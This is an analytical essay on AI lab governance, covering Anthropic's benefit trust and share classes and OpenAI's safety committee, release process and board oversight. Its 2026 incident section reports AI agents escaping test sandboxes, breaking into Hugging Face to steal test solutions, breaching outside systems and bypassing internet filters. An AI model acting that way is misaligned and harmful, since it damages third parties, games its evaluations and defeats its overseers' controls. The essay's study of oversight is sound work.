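According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust exists to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". The trustees advise the company and choose directors, but they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They do not approve model releases or decide which requests Claude refuses.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, describes the trust as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as a wealthy person's grandchildren, who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead, and under the 2023 terms, Anthropic and large, long-standing shareholders could sue to enforce it. The trustees may one day need to resist these same parties,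 so few would be likely to sue a trustee for doing too little.

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Under the 2023 terms, trustees served one year at a time and voted on who would serve next. Managers can therefore recommend or oppose candidates, but they cannot appoint anyone the trustees reject.

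Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation and chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano left in 2024 to work for the US government and later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The terms of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had ended by January 2026.

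The newer trustees know more about government and economics than about machine learning. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, runs a national security think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic later appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The company intends the trust to have five members.

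### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to vote from the right to a share of its profits. Three of its five classes of stock carry voting rights but no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
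| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share on general matters | Yes |

The single Class T share entitles the trust to a majority of the board's authorised seats, so the founders cannot outnumber the trust's directors by enlarging the board. If the board grew from seven seats to eleven, the trust would elect at least six.

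Class F is also a single share, and its percentage is fixed, so Anthropic can issue a billion new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides. At the end of September, each of the seven owned between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, counting certain options. That is a little under 2% of outstanding shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Four founders who together own about 7% of Anthropic can therefore decide any general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei, its chief executive and its president, would need two of the other five to agree.

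Seven founders will usually produce a majority, but six could split three to three. In a deadlock, the Class F votes generally follow those of Class A, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The ordinary shareholders would then decide the matter.

Class N shares let companies that supply or work with Anthropic invest large sums without gaining any of the general vote. These shares usually become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales increase the number of voting shares, but Class A as a whole still carries only 49.9% of the general vote.

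Public accounts disagree most about the role of the employees' Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report by The Information that described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, while Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections. The shares may matter most in a fight over the trust itself.

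#### After the founders

The founders' extra votes would last only while at least three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares, Business Standard reported, citing The Information's account of the plan. The founders agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so this condition is unlikely to end the extra votes before late 2027.

KSL reported that once most of the founders have gone and Class F has ended, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. On a seven-member board, only two or three seats would come up for election each year. Class A shareholders would decide general votes and elect three directors, but replacing all three might take up to three years. The trust would still choose the other four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from then on.

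The trust also may not be permanent. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that Class T ends or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, and says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but nobody independent of investors would choose them.

### Three conflicts

#### The trust wants a new chief executive

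Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is hiding test results from the board. They cannot dismiss him, so they take their evidence to the four directors they elected. Those directors owe their duties to Anthropic and must judge the evidence for themselves. If all four agree, they can dismiss him even if the other three directors vote against it.

If one of the four disagrees, the motion fails, but the trustees can remove that director, elect someone else and wait for another vote. They must also keep all four seats filled, because with one empty, a three-to-three vote would be a tie and Amodei would keep his job.

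The founders could not use their 50.1% to block his removal, because it does not apply to the trust's directors. But they could keep him on the board if he holds one of the three seats they control. His successor would then report to a board that included both him and his sister, who chairs it.

The trust therefore wins under the ordinary rules, but it would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The other founders lead much of Anthropic's research and could leave with their teams. Employees also have a lot of money at stake. The Tech Portal reported that non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders had to keep their shares for up to 180 days. An engineer with $5 million in shares might have been able to sell $500,000 worth. If the trust dismissed Amodei that winter and the price halved, the engineer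 would lose more than $2 million on the remaining shares.

The trust would have a much better chance of replacing the chief executive if the founders were divided. Another founder could take over with the staff's confidence and give them a reason to stay. If all seven founders opposed the dismissal, the four directors would probably lose the company's best researchers or reverse their decision.

#### The founders want to curb the trust

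Suppose the trust's directors have refused to approve a giant training run, and the founders want to cut the trust's board seats to two. The founders can win a general shareholder vote, but under Delaware law the board must normally propose a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's four directors can refuse to do so. A class of shareholders can also usually vote separately on a change that would harm its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could veto the change.

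The founders would need a special procedure to avoid both obstacles. A charter can provide one by stating in advance that a class's rights will change if certain other voting thresholds are met. Anthropic had such a procedure before 2026. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust.

Mowshowitz claims that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. This is consistent with the prospectus's cover, where Anthropic says that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors and that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". But the cover describes no procedure for overruling the trust, so it does not confirm his claim. The thresholds are also unconfirmed. The only figure comes from an automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026),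 which found that before November 2025, one of the two ways to change the trust's terms required 75% of certain votes. That figure predates Classes E and F and should not be applied to the current rules.

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can win this conflict only if enough employees side with them. That support is plausible, because employees work for the founders and most would gain if Anthropic grew faster. But many joined because of its promises about safety, and they might vote against weakening the trust if the directors it elected explained what they feared. The directors would have to explain this publicly or at least to the whole staff, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

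The founders could also weaken the trust without changing its rules. They help decide what the trustees learn about the company, and the trustees consult Anthropic about new trustees. If the trustees gradually came to share the founders' judgement on every important question, the trustees' right to elect four directors would make little difference.

#### Public shareholders want faster growth

Suppose that pension funds and other investors think Anthropic is losing customers because it tests its models for too long, and they propose that it release models sooner. The founders can defeat the proposal even if every other Class A shareholder votes for it. The founders can also re-elect the three directors outside the trust's control, and the investors have no vote on the other four.

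A hostile bidder would face the same obstacle. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example of the danger. He said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him as an owner. Anthropic's directors could consider the public benefit as well as the price. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have to deal with the founders and the trust.

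The investors could sue, claiming that the directors had failed to balance shareholders' interests with the company's other duties, but they would have a weak case. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities even when this reduced the value of their shares, as NDTV Profit reported. It also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from investors' interests, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

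Public shareholders therefore lose every vote if the founders and the trust oppose them. They can then put pressure on the company only by selling their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips and would reduce the value of the shares it uses to pay researchers. The founders might then decide to speed up development even though they had not lost a vote.

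In that case the founders and the public would be on the same side, and only the trust's directors could object. The founders' 50.1% protects Anthropic from investors who want to hurry, but the trust is the only part of the structure that could keep the founders themselves from rushing. Its directors could reject a budget or a release plan by four votes to three.

### What the trust has done so far

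The trust has been slow to use its main power. Its right to elect directors grew in stages as Anthropic raised money. In May 2024 it could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic expected this to rise to two that July and three that November, according to a report quoted in a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. On that schedule, the trust should have been able to choose a majority of the board before the end of 2024.

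The trust appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in May 2025, ten months after the trust was due to get its second seat. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026. His appointment gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats, about 17 months after the trust was due to gain the power to elect a majority.

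Observers disagree about whether the fourth director chosen by the trust was Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump who joined in February 2026, or Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. If it was Amodei, the trust's majority depended on her.

The trust's directors lost their majority when Kreps resigned on 22 May, leaving three of them on a board of six. Business Standard still listed a vacant seat in late September. Between November 2024 and that report, the trust's directors apparently held a majority for only about five weeks. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic blocked the trust's appointments. The trustees may have taken a long time to find people they wanted, but whatever the reason, the trust has one fewer director voting while a seat it fills is empty.

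The trust also has no public record of opposing management. The trustees did not publicly object in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. They may have argued in private or agreed with the change. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter has at least testified that his safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic's trustees have described no similar case, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever changed a decision.

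### The directors who watch over safety

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and runs a company that must test its products for years before regulators let it sell them. Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. They know how large organisations handle risk, but neither has built or tested frontier AI models, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a test is sound.

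Hastings is the lead independent director. Companies often create this role when an insider chairs the board, so that someone can organise the outside directors. He would be the obvious person for a worried trustee or researcher to approach.

Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq allows this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic has used that power to give one of its founders a larger role in governance. She cannot choose the directors the trust elects, but she can influence the search for the other directors and the board's rules.

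### How much protection the trust gives

Critics doubt that the trustees know enough about the danger they are supposed to guard against. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Of the first five trustees, Christiano had by far the most technical knowledge of alignment, and he left within a year. A trustee does not need to train models to choose a good director, and Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. But if none of the trustees can judge a technical dispute, they may not realise when they need a different kind of director. They could easily fix this by giving a seat to an experienced safety researcher who has no financial tie to an AI company.

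The trust's secrecy was a stronger objection before 2026. For three years, Anthropic cited the trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, but outsiders could not read the agreement or check how easily shareholders could overrule the trust. The prospectus disclosed much of this information and made the founders' power much easier to see.

Anthropic promises the "responsible" development of AI for humanity's "long-term" benefit, and the directors decide what both words mean. Experts told ABC News that this gives the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Vague wording is hard to avoid, because nobody in 2026 can specify which experiments will be safe in 2030. But it makes the trust's protection depend almost entirely on which directors the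 trustees elect.

Anthropic's defenders can point to how badly the alternatives have worked. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent the weekend of Altman's dismissal telling worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's must take shareholders' interests into account. That duty should make Anthropic's directors less likely to risk destroying the company, but it also makes them less free to do so if they believe the company has become too dangerous to continue.

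Israel's assurance was too strong. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. Four directors can still quickly dismiss a popular chief executive, and staff can threaten to leave.

Anthropic's better argument is that it divides power, whereas Musk alone holds it at SpaceX. Amodei needs the support of three other founders to win a general vote, and the seven founders together cannot choose most of the directors. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from a rushed release, though each would still keep about $4 billion at the offer price.

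On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders cannot vote him out for keeping that promise. The trust's directors can vote him out if he breaks it, but only if all four of their seats are filled, they find out in time and they agree that he has broken it.

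## Committees that can stop a release, and what they get to know

Directors can hold a chief executive to a safety promise only if they learn in time that something is wrong. At OpenAI this is the job of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee comes in at the end of a process that managers run, so its influence depends heavily on what those managers have already done and reported.

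### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three of them: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help someone with basic scientific training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can do all the engineering itself through connected laboratory equipment.

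Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Staff first run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the High threshold, or ask for a slower study, such as a trial in a real laboratory.

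If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the safeguard that blocks each one, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.

The group can give good advice, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject it. Managers can also decide without consulting the group. They appoint its chair, and they appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who objects to several launches may not be reappointed.

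The SSC can review the decision and demand reports from managers, and the board can reverse the decision "where necessary". But the framework does not require managers to wait for the committee's approval. If it did, the committee could stop a release by doing nothing. Instead, the directors have to notice a problem and object before the launch. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major" releases, which leaves open who decides whether a release is major.

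### Who sits on the committee, and what it can stop

The committee began in May 2024 with much less independence. Altman and three other directors led it, and they could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made Zico Kolter its chairman and said the committee could delay launches.

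The SSC had four members by November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. Kolter was the only machine learning researcher on the committee until Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left since, it has five members.

The Preparedness Framework is company policy, and managers make the final decision on changes to it. The committee's powers have a firmer legal basis in the agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general in October 2025. Delaware's terms allow the committee to require new safeguards and to halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had, and he described one as the ability to "request delays" until the company had met certain conditions.

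Kolter later described in court two formal requests for delay, which are weaker than orders. Managers accepted both, presumably knowing that the committee could have insisted. Nobody has seen what would happen if they refused such a request.

The committee's power over training is less clear. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but managers decide whether a model has reached that level. Delaware's terms give the committee oversight of both development and deployment, but the only thing they expressly allow it to halt is a release. To stop a training run, the committee would probably have to argue that stopping is a safeguard or persuade the full board to order the halt.

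This gap matters because a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. Engineers run unreleased models on real computers to train them, test them and get work done. The framework covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a large advance on earlier ones, but it is much less clear that managers would have to bring a routine test to the committee.

### What directors get to know

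Managers largely decide what directors hear. According to Helen Toner, OpenAI's board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, perhaps because the staff thought the launch too minor to report. Directors can't easily correct that kind of judgement, because they don't know what has been left out.

Keach Hagey described two more serious cases in her book *The Optimist* (2025). In late 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. A director heard about this from an employee in a hallway, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

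Toner found the first problem by asking for documents, but the directors learned of the second only by luck. Nathan Labenz, the outside tester who warned a director about GPT-4 before its release, noticed that the director had seen a demonstration of the model but hadn't tried it, although any director could probably have got access by asking.

A report can also mislead directors without containing anything false. Suppose testers ask for six weeks to find out whether users can trick a new model into helping with a cyberattack, and managers give them two. The testers find nothing, and the committee reads that expert testers found no serious weakness. A director would learn that the testers had wanted more time only by asking, which most directors would not think to do.

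Kolter probably would, since he runs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. But he still has that job to do, and the committee's other members have their own careers. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Two or three experienced evaluators who worked only for the SSC could read the original test results instead of the managers' summary.

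### Internal audit and other ways around management

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapted a way of managing risk that banks and other large companies already used. Under his proposal, the teams that build and sell an AI model are the first line and manage its risks day to day. A separate risk team, the second line, advises and challenges them. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether both are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

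In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors would give directors a more accurate view of the risks and would be a natural contact for whistleblowers. At the lab that cut its cyberattack test from six weeks to two, an auditor could compare the testers' original plan with what the committee read and find that four weeks of testing had been cut. If she did this for five releases, she could tell the directors whether the lab regularly shortened its tests.

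Schuett also acknowledged that auditors slow a company down and cost money, that there is little hard evidence they bring the benefits he described, and that they are useful only if they are able and willing to find faults. AI companies would have particular trouble finding able auditors. An experienced bank auditor knows what a bad loan looks like, but hardly anyone has audited a test for dangerous capabilities. Most audits also examine finished work, so they are better at showing that a process is unreliable than at stopping next week's launch.

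Directors can get information faster by talking to the staff. OpenAI's framework lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some exceptions for very sensitive information, so many employees could notice when a decision doesn't match the evidence. The committee could meet testers every month without their managers, as many audit committees do with a company's accountants. Some managers would resent this, and some testers would use the meetings to reopen arguments they had fairly lost. Those drawbacks are small compared with directors learning about a test in India from a hallway conversation.

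#### How the labs' written policies score

Few labs have promised arrangements of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave a reason and supporting quotations for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

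OpenAI scored 90% on board oversight, far above its rivals. Anthropic scored 25%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic had the highest score, 75%, for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, three times the median, so most could improve a great deal using practices that already exist.

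Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so OpenAI's 90% means that it has described a strong role for its board. A company that keeps careful records but says little in public would score badly. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its safety policy and OpenAI began to rewrite its own.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. Its December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. None of the eight scored better than a D on preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's existence. A small panel of experts assigns the grades, so a difference of half a grade means little, but both assessments show that even the best companies need to improve substantially.

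### What Boeing's directors had to do

Delaware law gives directors a reason besides their reputation to care about safety oversight. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and in September 2021 a Delaware court allowed the main part of the case to proceed.

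The court applied a rule from a 1996 case involving the health company Caremark. Directors act disloyally if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. These cases are very hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

The shareholders alleged that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that managers had no duty to report on it at set times. They also alleged that managers mentioned safety only when they chose to, that employees' complaints did not reach the directors, and that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. At that stage, the judge had to assume that these allegations were true, and the directors settled before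 a trial. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

After this ruling, a frontier lab's board would be foolish to rely on occasional updates from managers. OpenAI already has a safety committee, a written process and a right to reports, so shareholders would struggle to show that it had set up no system at all. They would have a better case if the directors ignored clear warnings, such as several escapes by AI agents in one summer.

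California has also made it easier to bring such a case. Courts have been more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. California's frontier AI law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with that law and with European rules, refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of release decisions. A director who knows that managers are skipping steps in the Preparedness Framework may now be ignoring a breach of the law.

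The duty still gives the public only limited protection. Boeing's shareholders could sue because the crashes had cost Boeing billions of dollars, and the settlement money went to the company. The passengers' families had to bring separate claims. At OpenAI, shareholders can sue the directors of the for-profit company, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. And no lawsuit will help much after an accident that destroys the company and does great damage beyond it.

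### The committee's record in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had several serious incidents in 2026, each of which called for a safety committee's attention. Neither company has said when its directors learned of the incidents, or whether a committee made or changed any of the decisions that followed.

| Event | Who acted, as far as outsiders know | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected and stopped them | During the harm |
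| OpenAI pauses some training, announced on 18 August | OpenAI; its research and safety executives explained the pause | After the break-in |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, August | Anthropic | After its models had entered three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | New safeguards came before the release |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, late September | OpenAI | After an agent got past its internet restrictions |
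| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | OpenAI | Before release |

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment with restricted internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw and used it to get online, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, then used stolen credentials and several more flaws to break into its systems and take the solutions.

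Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in while OpenAI was still investigating. The SSC's power to stop a release did not apply, because nobody was proposing one. The directors could have prevented the attack only by asking beforehand how OpenAI isolated its most dangerous tests and having someone check the answer. They may have asked and received a reassuring answer that the managers believed.

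Anthropic's directors had a similar problem. After the attack, the company reviewed its tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The earliest was in April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic's managers didn't know about a break-in for months, its safety and risk committee could not have learned about it from them. Anthropic then halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

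#### The August pause

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) gave that finding and the Hugging Face attack as the two signs of growing danger behind the company's new safety measures. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

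OpenAI said its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Brockman later said OpenAI had slowed several runs and gone through a very painful overhaul of its processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). These executives explained the pause in public, but OpenAI has not said who decided on it or whether the SSC asked for it.

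The new rules also show how little time there may be to stop an agent. OpenAI wants its monitoring system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alarm suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee of part-time directors can't work at that speed, but it can decide in advance who has the authority to stop a run, make sure nobody suffers for using that authority, and check the logs afterwards to see whether staff followed the rule.

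#### The release of Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same statement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model the most capable it had ever broadly deployed.

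OpenAI based its case on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of testers' attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

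These results are encouraging, but a director should have had questions about them. About one trick in twelve still worked on the model itself, so the release depended partly on other layers of protection, including software that monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. Astra might also have behaved well because it recognised the planted targets as a test. OpenAI's statement of 1 September doesn't mention the SSC, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors raised these points, or whether they saw the evidence before managers decided.

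There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. From 7 August, OpenAI treated Astra as a model that might be Critical. It kept many projects on hold but let others continue under stricter controls, which it could argue were the safeguards the framework required. In 2025, though, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became so capable. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Managers were therefore interpreting an unfinished rule about their own most valuable product. The committee was well placed to give a second opinion, and publishing one would have reassured outsiders.

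#### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's next pause came less than three weeks after Astra's release. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI acted after an agent had gone where it shouldn't have, though the known damage this time was much smaller than at Hugging Face.

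A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released the original Astra partly because it was good at staying within such limits, so directors can't assume that a safety result for one version will hold for the next.

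Holding the model back was OpenAI's best safety decision of the year, because it came before the public had the model. It would be strong evidence for the SSC if the directors had insisted on it over managers' objections. If managers decided on their own, it shows only that they were cautious in this case. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, confirms that the company held the model back. It describes a safety review at each stage of a model's life, with the SSC overseeing the process, but does not explain who made this decision.

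OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing secrets. For each major release or pause, it could publish when the committee received the evidence, whether the committee asked for changes, and whether managers made them. Kolter has cited the confidentiality of the committee's work, and some confidentiality is reasonable, since directors speak more freely in private. But his court testimony about past requests did the company no obvious damage.

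### Who briefs the committee

The committee also depends on who prepares its evidence. OpenAI had a preparedness team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in February 2026, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

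In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate areas of risk.

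The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. Specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner, but may also find it harder to oppose colleagues they see every day. For the SSC, it matters whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. The Hugging Face attack combined hacking skill with a willingness to ignore limits, and two specialists in separate teams might each have seen only one of these. If Jain now reviews all the risks together, the directors depend heavily on her and on her freedom to tell them things her managers would rather they didn't hear.

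There may be disagreements above her too. In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* described Brockman as pushing the company into a new business and towards a confrontation over safety. It also reported that in August he had told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending after only eight months. Her departure shows how quickly a senior executive can lose a job there, though it is not evidence of a safety problem. Safety staff who watched her departure may be careful about what they put in a report that Brockman will read. They might be franker with Kolter and Christiano in private, if the committee regularly asks them.

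## Whether a cautious lab can stay in the race

When a lab's directors or managers stop a release, they give its rivals time to catch up. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have long argued that a careful lab must stay close to the frontier to do any good. If they are right, even a perfectly informed board can be only as cautious as staying close to the frontier allows.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

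A lab that falls behind loses customers to better models, so it has less revenue to buy chips. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems leave for its rivals. Its safety team has to study weaker models than the ones it worries about, and lawmakers and other labs have less reason to ask for its opinion. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. On this view, a lab that refuses every risk soon has no influence over the risks other labs take, so it should accept some risk to keep pursuing its mission.

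Anthropic's leaders also hope to improve other labs by example, which they call a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company.

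The mechanism is believable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety policies after Anthropic published its own. But rivals have much less reason to copy a practice that delays their next model by three months than one that attracts researchers, which they have good reason to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) also worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

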